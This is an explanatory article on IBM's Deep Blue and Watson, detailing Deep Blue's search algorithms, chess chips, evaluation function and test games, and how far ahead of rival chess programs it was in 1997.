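# IBM's Deep Blue and Watson: how far ahead they were, and how long the lead lasted

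## What did IBM set out to do, and what counts as a lead?

IBM built two computer systems, Deep Blue and Watson, to beat the best human players at a game. Deep Blue played chess, and Watson answered the clues of *Jeopardy!*, an American television quiz show. Each was the first machine to defeat champions at its game.

On 11 May 1997, in New York, the world chess champion Garry Kasparov resigned the last of six games against Deep Blue and lost the match 3.5 to 2.5. No computer had beaten a reigning champion in a match under standard tournament time controls before, according to IBM's *Deep Blue*. Kasparov had won a match against an earlier version in February 1996.

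In early 2011, Watson defeated Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, the top two champions in the history of *Jeopardy!* The match finished on 14 January at IBM's research laboratory in Yorktown Heights, New York, and aired a month later. Watson had no internet connection, and it won more than three times as much as either opponent, according to the totals in IBM's *Watson, ‘Jeopardy!’ champion*.

AI forecasters disagree about whether the first project to reach an important capability will pull far ahead and stay there or have rivals close behind, which is why they take an interest in cases like Deep Blue and Watson. The dates of IBM's two victories are public, and other teams could later attempt the same tasks, so we can ask how far ahead each system was and how many years passed before another matched it.

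### Why IBM chose public contests

Computer scientists had wanted a champion-level chess machine long before IBM tried to build one. *Deep Blue System Overview*, by Hsu, Campbell and Hoane, counts this among the oldest "Grand Challenge" problems in computer science and traces the idea to Charles Babbage, who in the 1840s considered playing chess on his Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer. A grand challenge is a hard public goal with a clear test of success, and researchers who take one on hope that their methods will be useful elsewhere.

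IBM's managers gave the same reason. Jon Iwata, IBM's senior vice president for marketing and communications, told Big Think that the company built Deep Blue to force advances in computer science, not really to play chess. Paul Horn, IBM's director of research, told Rochester Review that the real lesson of Deep Blue was the importance of working on grand challenge problems.

IBM's researchers were also open about wanting publicity. David Ferrucci, who led the Watson project, listed three aims for a new challenge in his slides *Building Watson* (2010): scientific advances, relevance to IBM's customers, and capturing the public imagination. Under the third he wrote "The Next Deep Blue". The commercial interest was in finding answers in documents. The paper *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) pointed out that companies keep much of their critical information in ordinary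 prose, and that a search engine serves them badly if it returns the ten or twenty most popular documents containing two or three keywords. It named health care, compliance and customer support among the fields that might benefit from exact answers. Ferrucci said in MD News' *An Exclusive Interview With Dave Ferrucci* (2011) that IBM did not expect the quiz itself to earn money, and that health care was not the project's original rationale.

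Some people did not accept contests as research. MIT Technology Review's *a worthwhile contest for artificial intelligence* (2011) gives the objection that science advances when people learn general principles, while a team can win a contest with specialized tricks from which nobody learns anything new. On this view, outsiders should judge the published methods and ignore the result. Both IBM teams published their methods in some detail. The objection still matters for measuring a lead, because a public victory shows who was first at one task, but not how much of the winner's technique will carry over to another.

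### From ChipTest to Deep Blue

IBM's chess project began at Carnegie Mellon University, where in 1985 a graduate student named Feng-hsiung Hsu started work on ChipTest, a machine that generated its chess moves with a single special-purpose chip. Murray Campbell, a computer scientist and accomplished chess player, joined him. In 1988 their next machine, Deep Thought, became the first computer to beat a grandmaster (a holder of the highest title in chess) in tournament play.

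IBM then hired the people. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), in *Deep Blue*, recount that Campbell, Hsu and their colleague Thomas Anantharaman moved to IBM's research center in 1989–90, and that Joe Hoane replaced Anantharaman late in 1990. At IBM the group first built Deep Thought 2, which played in public from 1991 to 1995 while the team designed the chips for its successor. The 1996 machine that lost to Kasparov and the 1997 machine that beat him both bore the name Deep Blue; where the difference matters, the team called them Deep Blue I and Deep Blue II. Campbell and colleagues give these figures for the whole line:

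| Machine | First played | Chess processors | Positions searched per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChipTest | 1986 | 1 | 50,000 |
| ChipTest, modified | 1987 | 1 | 400,000 |
| Deep Thought | 1988 | 2–6 | 700,000–2 million |
| Deep Thought 2 | 1991 | 14–24 | 4–7 million |
| Deep Blue I | 1996 | 216 | 50–100 million |
| Deep Blue II | 1997 | 480 | 100–200 million |

Search speed grew by a factor of 2,000 to 4,000 in eleven years. The group spent most of those years at IBM, but its university machine was already beating grandmasters before IBM hired the group.

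### From a restaurant to Watson

With Watson, by contrast, IBM had the goal first and looked for a team afterwards. According to Time's *10 Questions for IBM's Watson*, Charles Lickel, a manager at IBM Research, was dining with coworkers in 2004 when nearly everyone in the restaurant crowded around the televisions to watch Jennings on *Jeopardy!*, in the middle of his 74-game winning streak. Lickel suggested a computer contestant. The idea went around IBM's divisions for a couple of years before it reached Ferrucci, according to the Computing Community Consortium's report on one of his talks (2011).

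Accounts of how Ferrucci took on the project differ a little. In IBM's own history, he pitched the idea to his bosses in 2006. In NASA's *ASK Magazine*, Ferrucci recalled that senior executives had been offering the project around for several years, that most people thought it was impossible, and that he was the only one willing to take it. His group studied the project's feasibility at the end of 2006 and concluded that a machine could reach the goal in three to five years. IBM committed to the project in 2007, and the match took place about four years after the study, within the group's estimate.

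The task was question answering, which means responding to a question in ordinary language with an exact answer rather than a list of documents. IBM already had experienced researchers in this field and a competitive system, partly because US government programs had funded earlier work. Many of these researchers hesitated to join. Ferrucci wrote that they preferred small projects that led to publications, and that he won over about a dozen, mostly in one-to-one conversations. He put the eventual team at 25, while he and his colleagues elsewhere gave a core team of about 20 researchers.

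### Lead, lag and matching criterion

A lead is the margin by which one team's system is ahead of the next best at a stated task. It can be measured in performance, such as rating points or the share of correct answers, or in time. A lag is the time between a first achievement and the date another team's system matches it. A stated matching criterion defines what counts as a match, such as beating a reigning champion or reaching the same accuracy on the same kind of questions.

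A large lead in performance doesn't always mean a long lag before rivals catch up. Rivals can close a wide gap in a year or two if the whole field is improving fast, and a narrow gap can last a decade if nobody else is trying to close it.

The choice of criterion can completely change the answer, as chess shows. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's deep blue chess grandmaster chips*, defined the "computer chess problem" as winning a match against the human world champion under regulation time control, with games no faster than three minutes per move. Both conditions make the task harder. Even grandmasters blunder in fast games, and a computer first beat one in 1977 at blitz, where each player has five minutes for the whole game. A computer first beat a grandmaster in a regulation game eleven years later.

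The same gap reappeared soon after Deep Blue's victory. In 1998 (Hsu's article prints 1988, evidently a slip), a program running on a PC beat Viswanathan Anand, then the world's second-ranked player, 4.5 to 1.5 in blitz and other shortened games, but lost to him 1.5 to 0.5 at regulation speed. Deep Blue's lead lasted about a year if beating a player of that rank in fast games counts as matching it. If a rival must instead beat the reigning champion in a regulation match, the lead still stood when Hsu published his article in 1999.

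### The Elo rating

Chess players measure a margin in performance with the Elo rating, a number for playing strength. The difference between two ratings predicts the score between the players. If D is a player's own rating minus the opponent's, then

expected score = 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400))

where the score is the average number of points per game, with one point for a win and half a point for a draw. Equal players have an expected score of 0.5. A player who is 100 points stronger can expect 0.64, at 200 points the figure is 0.76, and at 400 it is 0.91. Only the difference enters the formula, so a rating has meaning only relative to the other players on the same list. A rating from a list of programs that play one another does not translate directly into a human rating.

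The formula can also convert a match score into a rating difference. A player who averages s points per game against an opponent has performed as if D were 400 × log₁₀(s/(1 − s)). Deep Blue scored 3.5 points in six games against Kasparov, so s was 0.583, which corresponds to a lead of about 58 rating points. Six games are very weak evidence. The score was level before the last game, and if Deep Blue had lost it, the same calculation would have put it 58 points behind.

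### The rules of *Jeopardy!*

Three contestants compete. In each of the first two rounds, the board has six categories of five clues. Every clue has a dollar value, and the values double in the second round. The clues are statements, and contestants must phrase their replies as questions. Ferrucci and colleagues quote a clue describing the form in which a phosphor gives off electromagnetic energy when electrons hit it; the correct reply is "What is light?"

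When the host finishes reading the clue aloud, a light around the board comes on and contestants may press their buzzers. Anyone who presses too early cannot buzz again for half a second. The first to buzz successfully has five seconds to reply. A contestant who replies correctly gains the clue's value and chooses the next clue. After a wrong reply, the contestant loses that amount and the others may buzz.

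Because of the penalty, a contestant needs to judge how likely an answer is to be right before giving it. If the probability of being right on a $1,000 clue is p, the expected gain from answering is 1,000p − 1,000(1 − p) dollars. Ignoring what the opponents might do with the clue, this is positive only when p exceeds one half. Watson had to calculate its confidence while the host was still reading, typically in about three seconds.

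Contestants also bet on some clues. One clue in the first round and two in the second hide a Daily Double. Whoever picks that clue answers it alone, without buzzing in, after betting at least $5 and at most the larger of their current total and the highest clue value on the board. The game ends with Final Jeopardy, a single clue that is usually harder. All three contestants see its category, privately bet any amount up to their total, and then have 30 seconds to write a reply.

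For the computer contest, IBM and the show's producers excluded clues that depend on pictures or sound and clues that the host has to explain.

### Precision and percent answered

Winnings are a poor measure of how well a system answers questions, since a few large bets can decide a game. Ferrucci and colleagues warned that one or two games could not give a statistically meaningful result. They relied instead on precision, the share of attempted questions that the system answers correctly, and percent answered, the share of all questions that it attempts. The system gives each answer a confidence score and attempts only the questions whose score is above a chosen threshold. If the scores are reliable, raising the threshold reduces the number of attempts and improves precision.

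A system that would get 40 of 100 questions right if it answered them all has an accuracy of 40 percent, which is its precision at 100 percent answered. Perfect confidence scores would rank those 40 questions above the rest, so the system could attempt only the top 50, get 40 right, and reach 80 percent precision at 50 percent answered. It would make money on *Jeopardy!* that way. A second system with the same accuracy but worthless confidence scores would stay at 40 percent precision and lose money however few questions it attempted, because its scores would not separate right answers from wrong ones.

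A precision figure therefore means little without the percentage of questions answered. A comparison between two systems has to either hold one of these numbers fixed or report both across the whole range of thresholds. Ferrucci and colleagues estimated that a machine playing at champion level would have to answer roughly 70 percent of the questions with more than 80 percent precision, in three seconds or less each.

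## How did Deep Blue choose its moves?

Deep Blue chose a move by trying out billions of possible continuations, scoring each position where it stopped, and working backwards to find the move that led to the best score, assuming the opponent's strongest replies. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, outlined this design in 1949, and according to Hsu (1999) chess programs and machines still followed it half a century later. In this design, a move generator produces the possible moves, an evaluation function scores a position numerically without looking further ahead, and a search control carries the scores back to the current position.

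### Minimax on a small tree

Programmers measure how far a program looks ahead in plies, which are single moves by one side. If a computer could follow every line to the end of the game, it would need only three scores: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Chess has far too many lines for that, so Shannon proposed stopping after a limited number of plies and estimating which side is better off. Programs often express the estimate in hundredths of a pawn, so +100 means the computer is ahead by the equivalent of one pawn.

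Suppose the computer can play A, B or C, the opponent has three replies to each, and the search stops there, after two plies. The evaluation function gives the nine final positions these scores:

| Computer's move | Opponent's replies and their scores | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| A | A1: +30, A2: +50, A3: +90 | +30 |
| B | B1: −20, B2: +200, B3: +60 | −20 |
| C | C1: +80, C2: +10, C3: +40 | +10 |

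A good opponent will pick the reply with the lowest score, so A is worth +30, B is worth −20 and C is worth +10. The computer plays A. Move B would win two pawns if the opponent replied with B2, but a good opponent would not play B2. Programmers call this rule minimax because it takes the minimum when the opponent is to move and the maximum when the computer is. In a deeper tree, the two steps alternate back to the first move.

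### Alpha-beta pruning

Alpha-beta pruning gives the same answer as minimax with less work. The computer searches A first and finds that it is worth +30. It then scores B1 at −20, so B can't be worth more than −20, whatever B2 and B3 score, and the computer skips them. C1 scores +80, so C could still be better than A. But C2 scores +10, which makes C worse than A, so the computer skips C3. It has scored six positions instead of nine. If it had tried C2 before C1, it would have needed to score only five.

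The saving depends on the order of the moves. If the computer searches B first, then C, then A, each move is better than the one before, and it has to score all nine positions. With b moves available in every position and an even number of plies d, minimax scores b^d final positions, while alpha-beta with perfect ordering scores 2b^(d/2) − 1. For the small tree, with b = 3 and d = 2, that gives nine and five. A program with good ordering can therefore search about twice as deep for the same effort. Hsu estimated that the 1997 machine searched close to 40 billion positions per move. The full tree would contain roughly the square of that number, so he put the gain from alpha-beta at up to a factor of 40 billion.

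### Quiescence search

A search that stops at a fixed depth may stop partway through an exchange of pieces. Suppose the opponent's queen takes a pawn in B1, and the computer could capture the queen on its next move. The score of −20 includes the lost pawn but not the capture of the queen, which chess players value at about nine pawns.

Quiescence search continues past the normal depth and, in its simplest form, considers only captures. At each step, the side to move may capture or accept the position's current score. In B1 the computer can accept −20 or take the queen and reach +880, so it takes the queen. If the opponent then has no useful capture, the opponent's best reply to B becomes B3, at +60. That makes B better than A, so the computer switches to B.

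Quiescence search takes little computation for how much it improves play. Hsu cites an early measurement in which a program with quiescence search played as well as one that looked four plies deeper without it. Quiescence search usually multiplies the number of positions to examine by two to four, whereas four more plies multiply it by up to a thousand. Deep Blue's version also followed some checks (attacks on the king) and the moves that escape them.

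### Three layers of search

The 1997 machine ran on an IBM RS/6000 SP, a supercomputer with 30 processors on a fast network. Each processor controlled 16 chess chips, which makes 480 in all. One processor was the master and the other 29 were workers. In Hsu's example of a 12-ply search, they divided the work like this:

| Layer | Plies searched | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1–4 | Master processor |
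| Middle | 5–8 | 29 workers, with help from the master |
| Bottom | 9–12, then quiescence search | 480 chess chips |

Four plies multiply the number of positions by about a thousand, so the software on the processors handled less than 1 percent of the positions, although it controlled two thirds of the depth. The team could therefore make the search in the upper eight plies as elaborate as they liked without slowing the machine down, while the chips searched the last four plies with a simpler method.

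The machine used a standard technique called iterative deepening, searching in rounds that each went one ply deeper than the last. The master ran the early rounds alone because there was too little work to share. In later rounds it sent positions to the workers, which searched a few plies more and passed their final positions to the chips. The processors, but not the chips, also kept a transposition table, a store of earlier results, so they did not have to repeat a search when a different order of moves led to the same position.

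Before each search, Deep Blue set a target time by dividing the time left by the number of moves still to play before the next time limit, keeping some time in reserve. If the best move's score had fallen by 15 hundredths of a pawn or more since the previous round, the program kept looking for a better move, for up to about a third of its remaining time. According to Campbell and colleagues, it used that full allowance only once in the 1997 match.

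### Speed and efficiency

Each chip searched 2 to 2.5 million positions a second, so 480 chips could in theory have searched about a billion. Campbell and colleagues measured an average of only 126 million positions a second over the match, counting only searches longer than a minute. The machine searched about 100 million a second in positions with long forcing sequences and close to 200 million in quieter ones. Hsu gives 200 million as the sustained speed, which fits the quiet positions better than the match as a whole.

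At the average speed, a three-minute search covered about 23 billion positions. The team estimated from its match timing data that such a search reached an average full-width depth of 12.2 plies, meaning that the machine considered every move by both sides to that depth except those that alpha-beta showed to be irrelevant.

Much of the hardware's capacity went to waste. Parallel efficiency is the speedup over a single chip divided by the number of chips. On one processor with 24 chips, the team measured a speedup of about 18 in quiet positions and about 7 in positions full of forcing moves, for efficiencies of 75 and 30 percent. For the complete machine they had only indirect evidence, which suggested efficiencies of about 12 percent in quiet positions and 8 percent in forcing ones. At those rates, 480 chips would have been about 38 to 58 times as fast as one.

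Alpha-beta search is hard to divide among many processors because the program uses the score of the first move to decide what it can skip in the others. At many points in the tree, Deep Blue had to finish searching the first move before it could share out the rest. Some branches were also far larger than others, so the software stopped any chip that had searched more than 8,000 positions on one task and split the task up. The worst bottleneck was the master processor, which had to coordinate all the workers.

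The team knew about these losses but made few changes to the parallel code between the 1996 and 1997 matches, because they thought their time was better spent on the evaluation function. Hsu estimated that further software work could have made the system two to four times faster. A rival that used its processors more efficiently would therefore have needed fewer than 480 chips to match it.

### The chess chip

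The chip in Deep Thought only generated moves, while the new chip was a complete chess machine with its own move generator, evaluation function and search control. In *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess*, Hsu ranked speed below integration, which meant fitting all these parts and as much chess knowledge as possible on one piece of silicon. The chip had 1.5 million transistors, measured 1.4 centimeters on each side and used about one watt. It needed about ten clock cycles per position, where a general-purpose computer would have needed up to 40,000 instructions.

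The move generator was an eight-by-eight grid of circuits, one for each square of the board. To find a capture, the circuits holding the moving side's pieces sent signals along those pieces' lines of attack. The chip selected the most valuable enemy piece they reached, then sent signals back from that square to select the least valuable piece that could make the capture. A pawn taking a queen therefore came before a queen taking a pawn, which is the kind of ordering that alpha-beta needs. The grid worked out all the moves in order to pick one, which would be wasteful in ordinary software, but it did this in parallel and lost no time.

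Hsu also simplified the search control. The chip could determine only whether a position was better or worse than a test value. When a processor needed an exact score, it ran several of these searches with different test values to narrow the range.

### Dual credit with delayed extensions

Strong players don't look equally far ahead in every line. Campbell and colleagues learned this from a correspondence match that Deep Thought lost to Mike Valvo, who had clearly searched much deeper than the machine. They also expected Kasparov to attack in complicated ways. They kept the full-width search as "insurance" against simple errors and added a selective search that went further along forcing lines.

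A forcing move leaves the opponent with only one good reply, or very few. The ideal would be to search two plies deeper for every such pair of move and reply, but then the search would practically never end. The team's solution was an accounting scheme that they named "dual credit with delayed extensions". A forced reply earns credit, which can be a fraction of a ply. The program saves the credit as it moves down a line and spends it on extra depth only when the total exceeds a limit. In Deep Blue the limit was 2, and above it

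extra plies = credit − 2, rounded up to a whole number

A credit of 2.5 is half a ply over the limit, so the search goes one ply deeper and the credit drops to 1.5. With a credit of 3.25, the search goes two plies deeper and the credit drops to 1.25.

The program extends a line only when a side's total reaches the limit. Suppose each forced reply in the line earns 0.75. Two replies bring the total to 1.5, which is too low for an extension. A third brings it to 2.25, and the program searches one ply deeper. A single forcing move rarely matters much and the normal search can handle it, but a series of them may hide a winning combination, so the program uses the extra depth there.

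The credit is dual because each side has its own account. When one side spends credit, the other loses the same amount, though its account can't fall below zero. Both sides may have forced moves in the line of best play, and a shared account would then fill so quickly that the search would get out of control.

Several kinds of move earned credit. A move earned more if it was clearly better than every alternative than if it was one of two or three good moves. The only legal move in a position could earn a lot, since there were no alternatives to search if it turned out badly. The program also tested for threats by letting one side skip its turn. If that side then lost quickly, the opponent had a threat. Credits were generally larger near the start of the tree.

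In the team's experiments, the scheme typically reduced Deep Blue's full-width search by two plies. To see what it gained, Campbell and colleagues ran two positions from the 1997 match on Deep Blue Jr., a version with a single processor. One of the positions did not look like the sort in which forcing moves matter. In the twelfth round, the software searched at least 8 plies, but up to 23 in one position and 24 in the other. The chips typically added 6 to 16 plies. The team could not measure the combined depth directly, but estimated from simulations of the chips that the longest lines reached about 30 to 40 plies.

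### The evaluation function

At the end of each line, the chip added up the values of the features it found in the position. It could recognize about 8,000 features, from a certain piece on a certain square to detailed patterns around the king. The team could change the value, or weight, of each feature in software.

The chip evaluated positions in two stages. The fast evaluation took one clock cycle and covered the large, simple terms, mainly the values of the pieces and the squares they stood on. The slow evaluation took 11 cycles and scanned the board column by column for subtler features such as king safety and pawn structure. If the fast score showed that a position was much too good or too bad to affect the choice of move, the chip usually skipped the slow evaluation. This happened often because a search that tries every move includes many bad ones. Hsu reports that 60 to 90 percent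 of the positions in a typical 12-ply search are out of balance by more than a pawn, and that the chips needed the slow evaluation for only about 15 percent of positions at realistic depths.

Campbell and colleagues explain one of the slow terms in full, the value of rooks on files. A file is a column of the board, and a rook moves along files and rows, so it is more useful on a file without pawns in its way. For each file, the chip looked up a value for White and another for Black. Five facts determined which entry of the table it used:

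- whether there was an enemy pawn on the file (2 possibilities)
- how well the enemy blocked or guarded the file, or protected the pawn on it (4)
- whether the side had a pawn of its own on the file (2)
- how many of its rooks were not stuck behind its own pawns (3)
- how close the file was to the center (4)

Multiplying these together gives 192 entries for each side. Each entry had a base value, which was added directly to the total score. It also had two codes for files next to the enemy king. One applied when the kings had castled (moved to shelter near a corner) on the same side of the board, and the other when they had castled on opposite sides. The applicable code multiplied the base value by between 0.5 and 2 and added the result to the king-safety score. For example, with a base value of 20 and a multiplier of 1.5, the rook would earn 20 points directly and 30 for king safety.

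The chip then scaled the king-safety score by the number and value of the pieces left. This score could count in full on a crowded board and hardly at all in an endgame, so Deep Blue tended to trade pieces when its king was less safe than its opponent's.

Deep Blue also gave a rook about half the value of an open file when the pawn in front of it might be able to capture an enemy pawn and so leave the file. Campbell and colleagues say this feature was critically important in the second game of the 1997 match, which Deep Blue won.

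Putting all this in hardware had a large advantage. Adding a feature to ordinary software slows the program, so it searches less deeply, whereas the chip's features took a fixed time however many the team used. However, nobody could add a feature to the chip once it was made. Hsu provided a connection for an external reprogrammable chip that could have recognized new features, but the team ran out of time and never used it.

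The team made the weights adjustable because human opponents learn during a match. In 1996 Kasparov was level with Deep Blue after four games, then identified its weaknesses and won the last two easily. For the rematch, the team redesigned the evaluation function and increased the number of features from about 6,400 to over 8,000. Many of the new features dealt with problems the team had seen in the games against Kasparov or in practice games against the grandmaster Joel Benjamin. The team also changed weights between games in the 1997 match.

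Deep Blue's evaluation function came from years of testing as well as chip design, and the team did most of the tuning by hand. In one exception, an automated tool showed that the weights for the pawns sheltering the king were too low, and the team raised them before the match.

### Openings and endgames

Deep Blue could play some moves from an opening book instead of searching for them. Benjamin and three other grandmasters prepared the book, which contained about 4,000 positions with a recommended move for each. They favored positions that suited the machine, and Deep Blue checked each one in overnight runs. They prepared some lines with Kasparov's habits in mind, but none of those came up in the 1997 match.

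The book could be small because the team also had an "extended book", which they generated automatically from 700,000 grandmaster games. For a position that had occurred in those games, the program gave each recorded move a bonus or a penalty based on how often grandmasters had played it, how strong and how recent those games were, what results they led to, and whether commentators had praised or criticized the move. The bonus could be worth up to half a pawn. Deep Blue then searched as usual and chose a move with a 10-point bonus unless another move scored more than 10 points higher. This let it follow common practice unless the search found something better.

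When one move had a very large bonus and the others had much smaller ones, the program could play that move without searching. In the second game of 1997, the opening book supplied the first nine moves and the extended book supplied the next eight.

Deep Blue had endgame databases covering every position with five or fewer pieces, counting pawns, and some with six. They used one bit per position to record whether it was lost. The databases made little difference against Kasparov. Only the fourth game of 1997 came near a position that needed them, and the chips had enough built-in knowledge to recognize the likely draws.

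### Public ideas and custom hardware

Most of the ideas behind Deep Blue were in the published literature. Alpha-beta, quiescence search, iterative deepening and transposition tables were all in use by the 1970s or 1980s, and Hsu described every modern chess machine as in some way a clone of Chess 4.5, a program from the late 1970s. *A Gamut of Games* (Schaeffer, 2001) lists search extensions and parallel search among the standard improvements to alpha-beta. The basic method of the chip's move generator came from Belle, a Bell Laboratories chess machine that its designers described in print in 1982. The large endgame databases came mainly from CD-ROMs by Ken Thompson, one of Belle's designers.

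In 1988, members of the team also published an early method for searching deeper after a move that was clearly the best. Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues (1990) described Deep Thought in *Scientific American* seven years before the match with Kasparov.

Rivals could not have reproduced the chip, its evaluation function or the years of tuning from published work alone. The first version of the chip took three years to design, and Hsu's detailed article about the revised version appeared two years after the match. Even the team's later paper explains only one evaluation table in depth and summarizes the others. Copying Deep Blue would have required a chip designer, grandmasters to practice against, a supercomputer and a patient sponsor.

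Deep Blue's chips could still have been faster, because they were made with a manufacturing process already behind the state of the art in 1997. Hsu calculated that a new chip made with a more modern process could search about 30 million positions a second, at least 12 times as many as each of the chips that played Kasparov.

Rivals could catch up without copying the machine. Deep Blue did not use null-move pruning, in which a program stops searching a line early if the side to move would still stand well enough after skipping its turn. Researchers had published experiments with it by 1990, including one Campbell co-authored, but the team did not think the evidence was strong enough to build the method into their hardware. By 2001, Campbell and colleagues had written that pruning might have improved Deep Blue's search significantly. A programmer could try it on an ordinary computer without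 designing a chip, and the programs that later caught up with Deep Blue searched far fewer positions.

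## How far ahead of other chess programs was Deep Blue?

Deep Blue was probably several hundred Elo points stronger than the best commercial chess programs of 1997, but nobody measured the gap under good conditions. According to Hsu, the complete 1997 machine played only six games, all against Kasparov. The best evidence for its lead comes from tests the team ran with fewer chips, and the Kasparov games add some indirect evidence.

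### The 40-game test

In early 1997, while debugging the new chess chip, the team ran a single chip at 70 percent of its clock speed. A hardware bug also cut its efficiency to between 10 and 20 percent. The chip therefore worked at 7 to 14 percent of its regular speed, about as fast as the fastest commercial program on a PC with a 180 MHz Pentium Pro processor. At that speed, it played ten games against two of the top commercial programs and won them all.

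Hsu concluded with about 95 percent confidence that the slowed chip was at least 200 points stronger than the programs. A 200-point advantage gives an expected score of 0.76 per game, so if no games end in draws, the chance of ten straight wins is 0.76¹⁰, or about 6 percent. A smaller advantage makes that chance lower. Allowing for draws also lowers it, which strengthens the conclusion, because part of the expected score would then come from half points.

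The team played another 30 games with either a single chip or Deep Blue Jr., the single-processor version. Over all 40 games they lost only two points, for a score of 95 percent. The logistic formula turns this into

400 × log₁₀(0.95/0.05) ≈ 510 points

Hsu gave a range of 300 to 500 rating points, depending on the formula. A common shortcut, which multiplies the winning margin in points per game by 400, gives 360. Estimates from such lopsided scores are also very sensitive to luck. The logistic figure would have been about 440 if the chips had lost one more point, and about 640 if they had lost one fewer.

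Hsu warned that this rating had "no bearing on the real playing strength". The commercial programs had serious weaknesses in judging positions, which the chips exploited repeatedly. A program that makes the same kind of mistake in every game can lose every game to an opponent that happens to punish it, so these 40 games are weaker evidence than 40 independent trials. The team also ran the tests itself, and Hsu's article does not name the two programs or give the time limits, so outsiders could not repeat the games.

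The slowed chip had no speed advantage over the PC programs, so it must have won mainly through better evaluation and search. The complete machine was far faster than anything in these tests. The team's efficiency estimates imply that 480 chips were about 38 to 58 times as fast as one, which would make the machine that played Kasparov roughly 270 to 830 times as fast as the slowed chip. That speed would have increased the lead, but the team never reported games that show by how much. A lead of 300 points over the best PC programs is a reasonable low estimate for the complete machine, and 500 or more is possible.

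### The loss to Fritz in 1995

In 1995, it was unclear whether IBM had a lead at all. At that year's World Computer Chess Championship in Hong Kong, a prototype of Deep Blue lost to Fritz, a commercial program running on a PC, and Fritz won the title.

The prototype was Deep Thought 2, which had none of the new chess chips. Campbell and colleagues write that it began with 24 chess processors and that the team did not replace those that failed. Its evaluation hardware could not recognize endings in which each side has one bishop and the two bishops move on squares of opposite colors, which are much more likely to be drawn. The team added this knowledge in software, but that slowed the machine down and caused errors where the software and hardware searches met. The 1997 machine was also about 18 to 31 times as fast as Deep Thought 2 on average.

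One loss is weak evidence about the prototype's strength. Even a player rated 200 points higher than an opponent scores only about 75% against them, and Deep Thought 2 had won the ACM Computer Chess Championships, a major American event for programs, in 1991 and 1994. But the loss shows that a machine with special chess hardware could lose to good PC software. If IBM was several hundred rating points ahead in 1997, most of that lead probably came from the new chip and the work on the evaluation function after 1995.

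### Practice against grandmasters

Games against humans can help check the results against programs, since humans do not all share a program's weaknesses. Before the 1996 match with Kasparov, Deep Blue Jr. played three two-game matches using 24 chips. It beat Ilya Gurevich 1.5 to 0.5, drew 1 to 1 with Patrick Wolff and lost 2 to 0 to Joel Benjamin. Before the 1997 match, it beat Larry Christiansen and Michael Rohde by 1.5 to 0.5 each. Its score rose from 2.5 points in six games to 3 points in four, though against different opponents.

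Deep Blue Jr. also played the grandmasters who were working on the project. Their average rating was in the high 2500s, and Hsu reports that the machine beat them by better than three to one. He put its strength at over 2700, which would have placed it among the ten best players in the world. The logistic rating formula gives a somewhat higher figure, since a 75 percent score corresponds to an advantage of about 190 points. These were practice games, but the grandmasters knew the machine's habits better than any outsider did, and it was using a small fraction of Deep Blue's full hardware.

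### The 1996 match

Deep Blue I, the machine with 216 chips, played Kasparov in Philadelphia in February 1996. It won the first game, becoming the first computer to beat a reigning champion under tournament conditions. Kasparov won the second, and the next two ended in draws. In the fifth game, the IBM team declined his offer of a draw and the machine lost. Kasparov also won the sixth, for a final score of 4 to 2.

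A score of two points in six games corresponds to playing about 120 Elo points below the opponent. Schaeffer and Plaat (1997) recall in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* that the general view afterwards was that Kasparov had grown stronger during the match and would have dominated a longer one. He was learning the machine's weaknesses as he played, so the score reflects how quickly he could adapt as well as how strongly Deep Blue played.

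### The 1997 match

Most experts expected Kasparov to score at least four points in the rematch, which ran from 3 to 11 May 1997 in New York. He had just won a tournament at Linares, in Spain, with 8.5 points out of 11 against some of the best players in the world. The match went as follows:

| Game | White | Result | Later analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Kasparov | Kasparov won | Deep Blue missed a draw |
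| 2 | Deep Blue | Deep Blue won | Kasparov probably resigned a drawn position |
| 3 | Kasparov | Draw | Play stayed close to equal |
| 4 | Deep Blue | Draw | Deep Blue had a defense to a supposed win |
| 5 | Kasparov | Draw | Kasparov missed a win |
| 6 | Deep Blue | Deep Blue won | Kasparov went wrong on move seven |

Much of this analysis uses Deep Blue's logs, which IBM published in 2000. They list the moves the machine considered, their scores and the search depth. In *Komodo 8*, the first of three articles for the chess company ChessBase, Silver (2014) compared the logs with notes by the grandmaster John Nunn and with the output of Komodo 8, one of the strongest programs of 2014. He examined selected positions, so his articles do not give an error rate for all of Deep Blue's moves. ChessBase was also selling Komodo, but anyone with a modern chess program can check his findings against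 the published games.

In Game 1, Kasparov gave up a rook for a bishop and a pawn because he thought computers misjudged such trades. His advancing pawns eventually won the game. Deep Blue made its serious mistake on move 33, when it offered to exchange queens. Komodo took four seconds to find a move that kept the game level.

A bug reportedly produced Deep Blue's 44th and last move. According to later accounts, the program could not select a move, so a fail-safe picked one. The machine was already losing, so the bug did not change the result. Schaeffer and Plaat describe Kasparov as exuberant in front of the audience after the game, which does not fit well with some writers' suggestion that the strange move unsettled him and contributed to his later collapse.

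In game 2, Kasparov chose a closed position, in which pawns block the pieces that move over long distances. Computers usually played such positions badly, but Deep Blue outplayed him. On move 26 it advanced a pawn to open a second front. Nunn tried the position on several home computer programs, and none found the move within a tournament time limit.

Ten moves later, Deep Blue could have used its queen to win two pawns, but this would have allowed Kasparov to counterattack. Nunn noted that most programs, including the commercial programs Fritz and Hiarcs, immediately took the pawns. Deep Blue instead exchanged a pawn and then moved its bishop to the middle of the board, where it stopped the counterattack. Two positions are a very small sample, but Nunn did not work for IBM, and he compared Deep Blue with its actual rivals on the same positions. His results suggest that the lead was real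 and came partly from better judgment of positions.

In *Deep Blue's cheating move*, Silver (2015) found that three of that year's top programs, Houdini 4, Stockfish 6 and Komodo 8, made the same pawn exchange. Komodo also gave White a strong advantage after the queen move if the bishop move followed. Deep Blue therefore had more than one good way to continue.

Kasparov resigned after Deep Blue, playing White, made its 45th move. The move was a blunder, although Deep Blue's log recorded an advantage of 1.62 pawns for White. Chess players following the game on the internet soon found that Kasparov could probably have drawn with a queen move leading to perpetual check, an endless series of attacks on the king. His team waited until lunch the next day to tell him. When Komodo analyzed the position after the blunder, its estimate of White's advantage fell from about two pawns to 0.4 within four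 seconds. That brief search does not prove a draw, but it agrees with the analysis from 1997. Schaeffer and Plaat write that the drawing line was slightly deeper than Deep Blue could search.

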